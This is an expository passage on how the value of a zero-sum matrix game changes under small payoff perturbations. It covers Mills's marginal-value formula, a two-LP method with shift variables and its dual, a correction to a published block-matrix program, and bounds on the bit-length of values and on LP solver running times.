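The old pair of strategies, played against each other in N, gives the correct rate, but the row player must still adjust her strategy to get the increase. If she keeps (½, ½), column 2 still gives her only 1.5, so her guarantee does not change. To raise it by ε/8, she must shift about ε/8 of her weight from row 1 to row 2. The error from keeping her strategy fixed is therefore not caused by ties.

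Optimal strategies must also be unique for the value to have no kink at M in any direction N. Suppose N has a 1 in every cell of row i and zeros elsewhere, so that xᵀNy = xᵢ. Adding a small multiple of N to M raises the value at a rate equal to the largest xᵢ among strategies in O₁(M), and subtracting it lowers the value at a rate equal to the smallest. These rates agree for every row only if the row player has a single optimal strategy. The same test on columns shows that the column player must have one too.

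For a single cell, the formula splits into two factors because neither xᵢ nor yⱼ can be negative. When the payoff rises, the value rises at a rate equal to the largest xᵢ in O₁(M) times the smallest yⱼ in O₂(M). When the payoff falls, the value falls at a rate equal to the smallest xᵢ times the largest yⱼ. These are the right-hand and left-hand derivatives that Gross expressed through optimal strategies in 1954. In the running example, raising the entry in row 1 and column 1 raises the value at the rate 1 × ½ = ½. Lowering it does not change the value, since the row player can play row 2.

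Rates for single cells do not add up when there are ties. In the running example:

| Payoffs raised by ε | Rate of the value |
|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | ½ |
| Row 2, column 1 | ½ |
| Both of these | ½ |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0 |
| Row 1, both columns | 1 |

Rows 1 and 2 are substitutes for the row player, and improving both in column 1 raises the value of the game no more than improving one. A bonus in column 2 of row 1 does not raise the value by itself, because the column player avoids it, but when there is also a bonus in column 1, he cannot avoid both.

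Multiplying N by a positive factor multiplies the marginal value by the same factor. Raising entries of N never lowers the marginal value, and changing each entry by at most c changes it by at most c. The marginal value can still be as complicated a function of N as the value of a game, because when M is all zeros, every strategy is optimal and the marginal value in direction N is val(N).

When only the row player has more than one optimal strategy, the formula becomes the maximum of xᵀNy over x in O₁(M), where y is the column player's only optimal strategy. For each x, xᵀNy is linear in N. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so the graph of the rate of change as a function of N bends only upwards.

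*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs games with many optimal strategies by adding a column whose entries all equal some number below the value. For example, adding a column of ones to the game with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) lowers the value from 1.5 to 1. The column player must then play the new column, while the row player can put any weight between 0 and ⅔ on row 2. Raising the new column's entry in row 2 by ε therefore raises the value by ⅔ε to first order, while small changes in the other two columns leave it unchanged.

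Such cases can be easy even when O₁(M) has very many corners. In the game with a coin in one of k boxes, both players give every box a total weight of 1/k, so the row player's only remaining choice is which hand to use for each box. For any N, she compares the sums of the box's two rows and uses the hand with the larger sum. Adding these larger sums over all the boxes and dividing by k² gives the marginal value. With 50 boxes, this takes 50 comparisons, although O₁(M) has 2⁵⁰ corners.

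### The derivative of a maximum

In a game with a single column, the opponent has no choice, so the value is the column's largest entry. Mills's formula then gives the rate of change as the largest entry of N among the rows that tie for that maximum. This is the simplest case of a theorem by John Danskin on the maximum of a family of functions. Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, proves a general form of the theorem, in which the slope of the maximum in a given direction is the largest slope among the functions that attain the maximum at the starting point. The family must be compact, and the slopes must not drop suddenly at a limit of functions in it.

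The value of a game is a maximum of minimums, and Danskin's theorem handles the minimum but not the maximum. For each strategy x, it gives the slope of her guarantee as the smallest entry of Nᵀx among the tight columns. It fails for the maximum because these slopes can drop suddenly as x changes. In the running example, take the strategy (1 − δ, 0, δ) with a small δ > 0. At ε = 0, column 1 is strictly the worst column for her, and her guarantee starts to rise at the rate 6(1 − δ), close to 6. At δ = 0, both columns are tight and the rate is 0. Ignoring this drop and taking the best slope over O₁(M) would wrongly give 1.5, the rate of the best fixed strategy.

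Yu therefore treats saddle points in a separate theorem, which he credits to Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal. The theorem has the same form as Mills's formula, but the payoff can be any continuous function on compact strategy sets that has a continuous derivative in the parameter. The game must have a saddle point at every value of the parameter. Yu calls the equality of the max-min and the min-max of the derivative "surprising and probably hard to come up with" before one has seen the proof.

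### Infinitely many actions

The limit proof barely uses the fact that M is a table. Rosenberg and Sorin replace the two tables with functions f and g on compact sets X and Y. They assume that the game with payoff f + αg has a value for every α ≥ 0. They also assume that, under both f + αg and g, the row player gets no less at a limit of her strategies than the limit of her payoffs, and the column player loses no more at a limit of his strategies than the limit of his losses. The sets need not be convex, and the payoffs need not be linear.

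The formula can fail if the strategy set is not compact. Suppose the row player has no opponent and chooses among actions 0, 1, 2, .... Action 0 pays 0 in both f and g, and every other action i pays −1/i in f and 1 in g. Only action 0 is optimal in f, so the formula gives a rate of 0. But in f + αg she can get as close to α as she likes by choosing a large i, so the true rate is 1. The formula fails because the actions that approach this value have no limit point in the set. If we add a limiting action that pays 0 in f and 1 in g, the set becomes compact and the formula gives 1.

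Hartung's 1976 theorem allows unbounded strategy sets by weakening the compactness requirement. For each strategy of the opponent, the strategies that keep a player's payoff above a given level (or below it, for the column player) must form a compact set. The theorem also requires convex strategy sets and a payoff that is concave in x and convex in y, but the payoff may depend nonlinearly on the parameter. For matrix games, Attia and colleagues explain why this nonlinearity does not affect the rate of change. If the payoff matrix is M + εN + E(ε), where the entries of E(ε) shrink faster than ε, then E(ε) changes the value by at most its largest entry in absolute value, which still goes to zero after division by ε.

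Hartung also used the theorem to solve games in which each player's strategy must satisfy constraints. He starts from a game whose payoff is the column player's distance from satisfying his constraints minus the row player's distance from satisfying hers. If both can comply, the optimal strategies are exactly the ones that comply, and the value is 0. He then adds t times the real payoff. By the marginal value theorem, the value's rate of change at t = 0 is the value of the real payoff among complying strategies, which is the value of the constrained game. One can therefore approximate that value by solving the unconstrained game for ever smaller t and dividing its value by t. Many algorithms need a strictly concave-convex payoff, and Hartung shows that one can add t² times such a function without changing the limit.

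Rosenberg and Sorin wanted the formula for repeated games in which the present stage has weight α and the future has weight 1 − α. When α is close to 0, the future dominates. Sorin explains in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* that each player must then play optimally with regard to where the game goes next and, under that constraint, optimise his current reward. Sorin calls this the derived game.

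The formula developed in parallel in linear programming, where A. C. Williams published "Marginal values in linear programming" in 1963. Rockafellar (1982), in *Lagrange Multipliers and Subderivatives of Optimal Value Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, refers to the Mills–Williams marginal value theorem. He reports that E. G. Gol'shtein, and independently W. W. Hogan, extended it to problems that are convex in the decision variables and smooth in the parameters. The Lagrangian links these problems to games. It is a payoff function in which one player chooses the decision variables and the other sets a multiplier that penalizes breaking each constraint. The theorem of Gol'shtein and Hogan requires the set of saddle points of this game to be non-empty and bounded. Rockafellar proved a version in which the sets of optimal decisions and optimal multipliers may both be unbounded.

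## How does the max-min over optimal strategies become one linear program?

Mills's formula takes the maximum over x in O₁(M) of the minimum over y in O₂(M) of xᵀNy. This is not an LP as written, because it has a minimum inside a maximum and multiplies the unknown x by the unknown y. Computing the ordinary value poses the same two difficulties, and adding one variable z removes both.

That works because the column player always has a best reply that is a single column, so one constraint per column covers every reply and y is no longer a variable in the problem.

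In the restricted game, a single column may not be a legal reply. In the running example, M has rows (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2) and N has rows (6, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0). Playing only column 2 is not optimal in M, but an LP with one constraint for each column would let the column player play it with probability 1. The LP would then give 1.5, the unrestricted value of N, instead of the correct value, 3.

The linear program can use one constraint for each corner of O₂(M) instead of one for each column. For a fixed x, the payoff xᵀNy is linear in y, so it reaches its minimum over the polytope O₂(M) at a corner. The corners (1, 0) and (½, ½) give the constraints 6x₁ ≥ z and 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ z, and the largest z is now 3, at x = (1, 0, 0).

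Writing one constraint for each optimal corner works when there are two corners, but not in the coin game with 50 boxes if the hider, rather than the row player, has the spare choice. Suppose he can leave the coin heads up or tails up, and she just opens a box. He then has 100 columns and 2⁵⁰ optimal corners, so the LP would need 2⁵⁰ of these constraints.

*Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) addresses the same obstacle in games between competing algorithms. In one game, two search engines rank the same n pages, and a user with a random page in mind picks the engine that ranks it higher. With ten pages, each engine has 10! = 3,628,800 rankings to choose from, but the expected payoff depends only on each engine's 100 probabilities of placing page i in position j. The possible 10 × 10 tables of these probabilities form a polytope with a short description, since the entries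 need only be non-negative and each row and column must sum to 1. Immorlica and colleagues proved that whenever both players' strategies form polytopes with short descriptions and the payoff has the form xᵀNy, one LP of similar length gives the value. Their proof replaces the opponent's minimisation with its dual. The same step works here because O₁(M) and O₂(M) also have short descriptions.

### Fines instead of a rule

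Fix a strategy x in O₁(M). Its entries are now known numbers, and the column player's problem is an LP in y:

minimise xᵀNy subject to (My)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i, y₁ + … + yₙ = 1, y ≥ 0.

The awkward part is the rule My ≤ v, which keeps him inside O₂(M). Suppose the row player drops the rule and charges fines instead. For each row i she sets a rate σᵢ ≥ 0. The column player may use any mixed strategy, but he pays σᵢ for each unit by which row i's payoff in M exceeds v against it, and he gets back σᵢ for each unit by which it falls short. His total cost is

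xᵀNy + σᵀMy − v(σ₁ + … + σₘ).

If he obeys the old rule, he pays no fines and may get money back, so his cost is at most xᵀNy. His cheapest strategy under the fines therefore costs no more than his cheapest strategy under the old rule, whatever rates she chose.

Without the rule, his cheapest strategy is a single column again. The cost of column j is the j-th entry of Nᵀx + Mᵀσ, minus v times the sum of the σᵢ. So the smallest of these n numbers is a lower bound on the minimum we are looking for, and the row player should choose the rates that make it as high as possible:

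maximise w − v(σ₁ + … + σₘ) subject to (Nᵀx + Mᵀσ)ⱼ ≥ w for every column j, σ ≥ 0.

This is the dual of the column player's LP, so by the duality theorem its maximum equals the minimum of xᵀNy over O₂(M).

In the running example with x = (1, 0, 0), only row 3 needs a fine. Column 1 gives a payoff of 6 in N. Row 3's payoff against it in M is 0, one less than v = 1, so the column player receives σ₃ back. Column 2 gives a payoff of 0 in N. Row 3's payoff against it in M is 2, one more than v, so the column player owes σ₃.

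| Fine σ₃ | Cost of column 1 | Cost of column 2 | Cheaper column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Under the rule, his best reply to x is (½, ½), which costs 3. A fine of 3 gives the same value without using y. A lower fine doesn't deter him from column 2, and a higher one makes the refund on column 1 too large.

### The marginal-value LP

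It remains to choose the best x. The inner problem is now a maximisation like the outer one, so the two merge into a single maximisation over x, σ and w:

maximise w − v(σ₁ + … + σₘ)

subject to (Nᵀx + Mᵀσ)ⱼ ≥ w for every column j,

(Mᵀx)ⱼ ≥ v for every column j,

x₁ + … + xₘ = 1, x ≥ 0, σ ≥ 0.

Every term is linear, because y has been eliminated and x never multiplies σ. The optimum is the value of the restricted game. The number v must be known first, since otherwise v times the sum of σ would be a product of unknowns. The calculation therefore takes two LPs, the ordinary one for v and then this one.

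The program's 2m + 1 variables are the m entries of x, the m entries of σ, and w. Apart from the sign conditions, its constraints are 2n column inequalities and one equation. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this program as twice the size of the game.

| Game | Variables, value LP | Variables, marginal-value LP | Column inequalities, value LP | Column inequalities, marginal-value LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
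| m rows, n columns | m + 1 | 2m + 1 | n | 2n |
| Running example | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin, 50 boxes, heads or tails | 51 | 101 | 100 | 200 |

### The dual program

Any feasible x, σ and w give a lower bound on the marginal value. To get upper bounds, we multiply the constraints by weights and add them up, as we did for the ordinary value. Give the inequality (Nᵀx + Mᵀσ)ⱼ ≥ w a weight yⱼ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and give (Mᵀx)ⱼ ≥ v a weight τⱼ ≥ 0. The sum is

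xᵀNy + σᵀMy + xᵀMτ ≥ w + v(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

If we choose y so that My ≤ v in every row, then σᵀMy is at most v times the sum of σ. Moving that term to the other side gives

w − v(σ₁ + … + σₘ) ≤ xᵀ(Ny + Mτ) − v(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

The left side is the objective. On the right, x averages the entries of Ny + Mτ, so the average is at most the largest of them, which we call t. The lowest upper bound of this kind is the optimum of the dual LP:

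minimise t − v(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

subject to (Ny + Mτ)ᵢ ≤ t for every row i,

(My)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i,

y₁ + … + yₙ = 1, y ≥ 0, τ ≥ 0.

Starting from the min-max and penalizing the row player instead gives the dual LP, in which τⱼ is her penalty for each unit by which her payoff in column j falls below v. So the first LP computes the max-min over optimal strategies, and its dual computes the min-max.

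Any x in O₁(M) gives a feasible solution to the first LP, with σ = 0 and w equal to the smallest entry of Nᵀx, and any y in O₂(M) gives one to the dual, with τ = 0 and t equal to the largest entry of Ny. By the duality theorem, both LPs have optimal solutions with the same optimal value, which we call d.

At an optimal pair of solutions, every inequality in the derivation above holds with equality. In particular, σᵀMy equals v times the sum of the entries of σ, so the fine σᵢ can be positive only if row i's payoff against the column player's optimal y is exactly v. In the running example, row 3 appears in no optimal strategy of M, yet its payoff against (½, ½) is exactly 1.

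### Solving the running example by hand

With v = 1, the optimality constraints force x₃ = 0, and the LP becomes

maximise w − σ₁ − σ₂ − σ₃

subject to w ≤ 6x₁ + σ₁ + σ₂,

w ≤ 2x₂ + σ₁ + σ₂ + 2σ₃,

x₁ + x₂ = 1, all variables except w non-negative.

Raising σ₁ or σ₂ by 1 lets w rise by 1 but also subtracts 1 from the objective, so we gain nothing and can leave both at 0. Raising σ₃ by 1 also subtracts 1, but it raises column 2's limit on w by 2. This increases the objective as long as column 2's limit is the lower one.

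Write x = (p, 1 − p, 0). The two limits on w are 6p and 2 − 2p + 2σ₃, which are equal when σ₃ = 4p − 1. This is allowed for p ≥ ¼, and the objective is then 6p − (4p − 1) = 2p + 1. It is largest at p = 1, where σ₃ = 3 and w = 6, so the optimum is 6 − 3 = 3. For p < ¼ the best choice is σ₃ = 0, and the objective 6p is below 1.5.

The dual solution y = (½, ½), τ = (0, 0), t = 3 certifies the answer. The entries of Ny are 3, 1 and 0, none of them above t, and the entries of My are all 1. The primal and dual solutions are feasible and each has objective value 3, so both are optimal, and anyone can check this without solving either LP.

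If σ had to be zero, the best choice would be p = ¼, with an objective of 1.5. That is the rate for a row player who must keep one strategy for all small ε. The variable σ₃ accounts for the other 1.5.

In direction −N, the LP has the optimal solution x = (0, 1, 0), σ = (0, 0, 1) and w = 0, and its optimum is 0 − 1 = −1. This time τ must be non-zero in the certificate. With y = (½, ½) and τ = (1, 0), the entries of −Ny + Mτ are −2, 0 and 0, so t = 0 is feasible and the dual objective is 0 − 1 = −1. With τ = 0, row 3 would require t ≥ 0, and the best upper bound on the rate from the dual would be 0.

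### How σ changes the strategy

So far σ has been a list of fines, but it also gives the row player a strategy for the changed game. Let x, σ and w be an optimal solution, and let s be the sum of the σᵢ. For a given ε, she adds εσ to x and rescales, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

(x + εσ)/(1 + εs).

Before the rescaling, her payoffs against the columns of M + εN are the entries of

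(M + εN)ᵀ(x + εσ) = Mᵀx + ε(Nᵀx + Mᵀσ) + ε²Nᵀσ.

The LP's constraints bound the first two terms. Each entry of Mᵀx is at least v, and each entry of Nᵀx + Mᵀσ is at least w. Let a be the smallest entry of Nᵀσ. Every column then pays at least v + εw + ε²a. Since the optimum is d = w − vs, we can replace w with d + vs, which turns this bound into v(1 + εs) + εd + ε²a. After rescaling, the strategy guarantees her at least

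v + (εd + ε²a)/(1 + εs).

The second constraint thus keeps her payoff from dropping at ε = 0, and the first makes it rise at rate d in every column. The rescaling reduces her payoff by vs per unit of ε, so the objective subtracts this term.

The column player does the same with a solution of the dual. He plays (y + ετ)/(1 + εr), where r is the sum of the τⱼ. If b is the largest entry of Nτ, this holds the row player to at most

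v + (εd + ε²b)/(1 + εr).

The value of M + εN lies between these two numbers, and both equal v + εd apart from terms of order ε². So the rate of change is d, which proves Mills's formula a second time. The earlier proof, by limits, shows that the rate settles down to the right number, but not how quickly. Here we can read off an error bound. Let K be the largest absolute value of an entry of N. Then |d| ≤ K, a ≥ −Ks and b ≤ Kr, and therefore

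|val(M + εN) − v − εd| ≤ 2K·max(s, r)·ε²

for every ε ≥ 0. In the running example K = 6, s = 3 and r = 0, so the bound is 36ε². The actual error is 9ε²/(1 + 3ε). At ε = 0.01 these are 0.0036 and about 0.0009.

The solution σ = (0, 0, 3) does better than the general bound suggests. It gives the strategy (1, 0, 3ε)/(1 + 3ε). Row 3 of N is zero, so a = 0 and the guarantee is

1 + 3ε/(1 + 3ε) = (1 + 6ε)/(1 + 3ε),

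the exact value of the game for ε up to 1/3. The LP at ε = 0 has produced an optimal strategy for that whole range. The same happens in direction −N, where σ = (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 1, ε)/(1 + ε), the optimal strategy we found earlier from the changed table.

### Where the weight comes from

The row player has to take weight away from row 1, and the rescaling does this even though σ cannot be negative. As ε starts to grow, the probability of row i changes at the rate σᵢ − s·xᵢ. In the running example these rates are (0, 0, 3) − 3·(1, 0, 0) = (−3, 0, 3), so weight moves from row 1 to row 3 at rate 3. This is why σ and τ are called shift variables.

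Only these net rates matter to first order, and many σ give the same rates. If we add a multiple λ ≥ 0 of x to σ and λv to w, the constraints still hold and the objective stays the same. So σ = (1, 0, 3) with w = 7 is also optimal in the running example. It gives the strategy (1 + ε, 0, 3ε)/(1 + 4ε), whose guarantee at ε = 0.01 is 1.0288, less than the exact value of 1.0291. It makes sense to choose an optimal σ with a small sum to keep the error small.

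The dual also has several solutions here, and the simplest one need not give the best strategy. With τ = 0, the column player keeps (½, ½) and may lose up to 1 + 3ε, slightly more than the value. The solution y = (½, ½), τ = (0, 3) and t = 6 gives the same rate, 6 − 3 = 3. The strategy built from it puts probability 1/(2 + 6ε) on column 1 and is exactly optimal for ε up to 1/3.

Sometimes no optimal σ gives an exactly optimal strategy. Take the game with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), whose value is 1.5, and raise both payoffs in column 1 by ε. The unique optimal strategies x = (½, ½) and y = (¼, ¾) give a rate of ¼, and the exact value is 1.5 + ε/4. To attain it, the row player must play row 1 with probability ½ − ε/4. In the LP, the two column constraints are

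w ≤ 1 + 3σ₁ and w ≤ σ₁ + 2σ₂.

Both inequalities must hold with equality at an optimum, because y puts positive probability on both columns. So σ₂ = σ₁ + ½, and s is at least ½. The best choice, σ = (0, ½), gives row 1 the probability 1/(2 + ε). At ε = 0.1, this strategy guarantees a payoff of 1.5238, while the game's value is 1.525.

### Mills's block matrix

The program looks simpler if the value of M is 0. We can always arrange this by subtracting v from every entry of M, which changes neither the optimal strategies nor the marginal value. The objective is then just w, and the constraints on the columns are

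Nᵀx + Mᵀσ ≥ w and Mᵀx ≥ 0.

Put the payoffs into a table with one column of blocks for x and one for σ:

| | x | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of order ε | N | M |
| Terms of order 1 | M | 0 |

Mills's program follows this pattern. The bottom row contains the players' earnings before the change, which do not involve the shift σ. The top row contains the amount added per unit of ε, partly from the new payoffs under the old strategy and partly from the old payoffs under the shift. Transposing the table swaps the players but keeps the pattern, so the dual has the same form.

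Mills's actual matrix is somewhat larger, because it must also include the objective and the equations. As Attia and colleagues explain, an LP that maximises cᵀX subject to b + AX ≥ 0 and X ≥ 0 can be written as one matrix, with 0 and c in the top row and b and A below. To write the value LP of M in this form, they split the free variable z into a difference of two non-negative variables, and the equation x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 into two inequalities. The resulting matrix M̃ is Mᵀ with a border of three extra rows and three extra columns. Mills's matrix has Ñ and M̃ in its top half and M̃ and 0 in its bottom half, where Ñ is the bordered version of N.

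Attia and colleagues also print the program that this matrix stands for:

maximise z + u

subject to Nᵀx + Mᵀσ ≥ z + u and Mᵀx ≥ z in every column,

x₁ + … + xₘ = 1, σ₁ + … + σₘ = u₀, and x, σ, u₀ ≥ 0.

The printed program lets both z and u take any sign, but it should require z ≥ 0. The first row of M̃ holds the objective of the value LP, and in the bottom half of the block matrix that row becomes this constraint. With the constraint, z must be 0, because no strategy guarantees more than 0 in M, so x is optimal and u takes the place of w. If the constraint is omitted, z can be arbitrarily low while u compensates, and the condition Mᵀx ≥ z no longer restricts x.

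The effect appears in a game with one column. Let M have rows (0) and (−1), and let N have rows (0) and (5). For ε up to 1/5, the row player does best by playing row 1 and getting 0, so the marginal value is 0. The printed program, however, allows x = (0, 1), σ = (0, 0), z = −1 and u = 6, and its optimum is 5.

The omission of z ≥ 0 is easy to miss because the program without it still computes something sensible, the value of N when only the column player has to stay optimal in M. In the running example, this differs from the marginal value only in direction −N. *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory* (Saona Urmeneta, 2025) reprints the program with z free. Adding z ≥ 0 corrects the program and barely changes its size, so the running-time bound that Attia and colleagues derive from it still holds.

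## Why is the problem solvable in polynomial time, and how long do the numbers get?

Computing a marginal value takes two LPs. The first is the value LP of M, which gives v, and the second is the marginal-value LP, which has v in its input. LPs can be solved in time polynomial in the length of their input, so the second LP could be slow if v were very long. We therefore need a proof that the length of v is polynomial in the length of M, and a way to compute v exactly.

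### Length and size

The bit-size of a game is the number of binary digits (bits) needed to write down its payoffs. An integer between −100 and 100 takes eight bits, seven for its size and one for its sign, so a 10 × 10 table of such integers takes 800 bits, and M and N together take 1,600. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the bit-size.

A number's length grows much more slowly than its size. Going from three-digit to six-digit payoffs doubles their length but multiplies their size by a thousand. An algorithm whose running time grows like the cube of the length then takes eight times as long, while one whose running time grows in proportion to the payoffs takes a thousand times as long and isn't polynomial.

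Counting additions and multiplications isn't enough either. Squaring 3 thirty times in a row takes only thirty multiplications, but the result has more than 500 million digits. *Interior point methods are not worse than Simplex* (2022) distinguishes two ways of counting steps. In the real-number model, every operation takes one step, however long the numbers are. In the Turing model, which describes actual computers, a polynomial-time algorithm must also keep the numbers short throughout the calculation.

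Even Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, needs care in the Turing model. If we avoid fractions by cross-multiplying rows, the entries can double in length with every variable we eliminate. Jack Edmonds showed in the 1960s how to keep them short. If we reduce the numbers properly, each one is a determinant of part of the original table or a ratio of two such determinants, and a determinant is never much longer than the table itself. We will use the same fact to bound the length of v.

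### Khachiyan's ellipsoid method

Dantzig's simplex method, the oldest general algorithm for LPs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. It is fast in practice but takes exponentially many steps on some inputs. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that LPs are solvable in polynomial time. He used the ellipsoid method, which *On the Turing model complexity of interior point methods for semidefinite programming* (2015) credits to Yudin and Nemirovski.

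The ellipsoid method looks for a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. For a game, these can be Mᵀx ≥ t ≥ My and the rules for probabilities, with m + n + 1 unknowns and no objective. The method starts with a ball so large that it must contain a solution, and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, all solutions lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The method then computes the smallest ellipsoid around that half of the ball and repeats the test at the new centre. With 21 unknowns, as in a 10 × 10 game, each step shrinks the volume by at least 2%.

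The length of the input determines when the ellipsoid method can stop. If the inequalities have a solution and we loosen them very slightly, their solutions fill a volume of at least 2^(−p(L)), where L is the bit-size of the input and p is a polynomial. One of the ellipsoid's centres must satisfy the loosened inequalities before the ellipsoid shrinks below that volume, and rounding this centre carefully gives an exact solution.

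L usually denotes the bit-size of an LP. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that longer numbers make each operation of the ellipsoid method slower and also increase the number of operations. An algorithm that OpenAI published in November 2026 removes the second effect. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method needs on the order of n⁶L operations for n variables, according to *A Quantum Interior-Point Predictor-Corrector Algorithm for Linear Programming* (2019), and it has never been competitive in practice.

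### Karmarkar's interior-point method

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a faster polynomial method that needs on the order of n³·⁵L operations. This reduces the count by a factor of n²·⁵, or about 2,000 for an LP with 21 variables. His method moves through the interior of the feasible region and approaches the boundary only at the end. Most of its successors add a penalty to the objective that grows near the boundary, then reduce the penalty's weight step by step, so that the point that optimizes this combined objective moves towards the LP's optimum. Each step requires solving one system of linear equations. About √n steps reduce the distance to the optimal value by a constant factor, so about √n·L steps make it small enough to identify an optimal corner exactly.

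These methods also work well in practice. *ArcLP* (2026) is a Matlab implementation of one with the √n·L bound. In its tests, it was more efficient and more robust than Mehrotra's algorithm, long the standard choice.

For LPs with about as many constraints as variables, the main bounds are:

| Method | Operations, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Khachiyan, 1979 | n⁶L |
| Karmarkar, 1984 | n³·⁵L |
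| Gonzaga, 1988, and Vaidya, 1990 | n³L |
| Fastest methods as of 2025 | about n²·³⁷, times logarithmic factors |

The last row comes from *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025), which observes that solving an LP now takes hardly more time than multiplying two n × n matrices. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication was then 2.37, and an OpenAI model has since lowered it to 9/4 (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). This doesn't automatically lower the LP exponent to 9/4, because the full bound also depends on how fast one can multiply rectangular matrices.

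The fastest bounds count operations on real numbers and apply to approximate answers, with a logarithmic factor for the accuracy. An exact answer takes longer, by a factor of at least the number of variables times L according to *The Communication Complexity of Optimization* (2019), which also notes that some intermediate numbers have L bits or more, making single operations slow. In an interior-point method, each step starts from the output of the last, so the numbers can grow at every step. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) describes the usual remedy of solving the equations approximately and rounding the result. Rounding does little harm because a point in the interior can move slightly and still be feasible.

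### How long is v?

Suppose all payoffs of M are integers between −B and B. By the Shapley–Snow formula, M has a square submatrix C, with k rows and k columns, such that

v = det C / S,

where S is the sum of the cofactors of C. Both numbers are integers, so v is a fraction, and we need to bound S.

The sum S is minus the determinant of the larger table formed by adding a column of ones to the right of C, a row of ones below it, and a 0 in the corner. For the game with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), the larger table has rows (3, 1, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Its determinant is −4, and the cofactors of the game add up to 4.

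Hadamard's inequality bounds a determinant by the product of the lengths of its rows, where the length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (The determinant is the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the rows, and slanting a box only reduces its volume.) Each of the first k rows contains k payoffs and a 1, so its length is at most √(kB² + 1). The last row contains k ones and a 0, so its length is √k. Therefore

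|S| ≤ √k · (kB² + 1)^(k/2).

The numerator det C is at most (B√k)ᵏ by the same inequality.

For a 10 × 10 game with payoffs up to 100, the bound on the denominator is √10 · 100,001⁵, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵, which takes 85 bits. The numerator takes up to 84 bits. The fraction is about a fifth as long as the 800-bit table, so inserting it adds little to the length of the second LP. But it can be too long for ordinary floating-point numbers, which have 53 significant bits.

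In general, the length of the denominator grows like k·log₂(B√k), while the table needs about k²·log₂ B bits. If the payoffs are fractions, we first multiply them all by a common denominator. This multiplies the value by the same number and doesn't change the optimal strategies. The common denominator has at most as many bits as the original denominators combined.

Long denominators do occur, even when the payoffs are tiny. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) contains a family of games with payoffs 0, ½ and 1. Doubling the payoffs gives an m × m table with 2 on the diagonal, 0 above it and 1 below it. For m = 3 the rows are (2, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 2). To make all rows equally good, the column player must give each column half the weight of the column before it, and the value is

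2ᵐ/(2ᵐ − 1).

With m = 60, the value exceeds 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁸. The floating-point numbers next to 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ away, so a computer using floating point rounds the value down to exactly 1. In the column player's only optimal strategy, the last column has probability 1/(2⁶⁰ − 1), so it comes up about once in 10¹⁸ rounds. Hansen and colleagues study how small such probabilities can get, and define the "patience" of a strategy as one divided by its smallest non-zero probability. This strategy therefore has very high patience.

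### How long is the marginal value?

A similar argument bounds the answer to the second LP. Let v = p/q, let k now be the number of rows or columns in the game, whichever is smaller, and let B bound the payoffs in both M and N.

The LP reaches its optimum at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, w and the non-zero entries of x and σ solve a square system of at most 2k + 1 linear equations, each of which is a constraint that holds with equality. The coefficients are all payoffs from M and N, zeros, ones or minus ones. The value v appears only on the right-hand side and in the objective.

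By Cramer's rule, each variable is a quotient of two determinants. The denominator D is the determinant of the coefficients, an integer. In the numerator, the right-hand side replaces one column, which brings in v once and adds a factor q to the denominator. The objective w − v(σ₁ + … + σₘ) multiplies by v again and adds another q. So the marginal value is a fraction with denominator q²D, and Hadamard's inequality gives

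|D| ≤ √(2k) · (2kB² + 1)ᵏ.

For the 10 × 10 game with payoffs up to 100, D takes at most 179 bits and q²D at most 348. The answer is longer than v but shorter than the 1,600-bit input.

We can check this on the game with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), whose value is 3/2. Raising the payoff in row 1 and column 1 raises the value at the rate 1/8. One corner that attains this rate has x = (½, ½), σ = (0, ¼) and w = ½, where the objective is ½ − (3/2)(¼) = 1/8. Its system of equations has determinant 6, so the denominator is 2² · 6 = 24, and 1/8 = 3/24.

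In the family with 2 on the diagonal, the marginal value can have a denominator twice as long as the value's. The optimal strategies are unique, so raising one payoff raises the value at a rate equal to the probability of playing its row times the probability of playing its column. For the top right payoff, both probabilities are 1/(2ᵐ − 1), the smallest in each strategy, so the rate is 1/(2ᵐ − 1)². For m = 60, that is about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷.

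Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, rely on the general fact behind these calculations, which is that a polytope described by short inequalities with rational coefficients has corners with short rational coordinates. They also note that asking for exact answers only makes sense when the payoffs are rational, because a payoff like √2 has no finite expansion and would make the input infinitely long.

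### Why a rounded value is not enough

It seems natural to round v to nine decimal places and carry on. The following game shows what goes wrong. The column player has only one column, and the row player has two rows:

| | M | N | M + εN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −δ | 1 | ε − δ |

Let δ = 2⁻⁶⁰, which takes about 60 bits to write down. The row player picks the better row, so the value of M + εN is 0 for ε ≤ δ and ε − δ for ε > δ. The value of M is 0, only row 1 is optimal, and the marginal value is 0.

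The marginal-value LP gives that answer if v = 0 and the solver respects every constraint. Other inputs and other solvers give different results:

| Number entered for v | Constraint violations the solver accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 | Up to δ | About 1 |
| δ, too high | None | No feasible solution |
| −δ, too low | None | No finite optimum |

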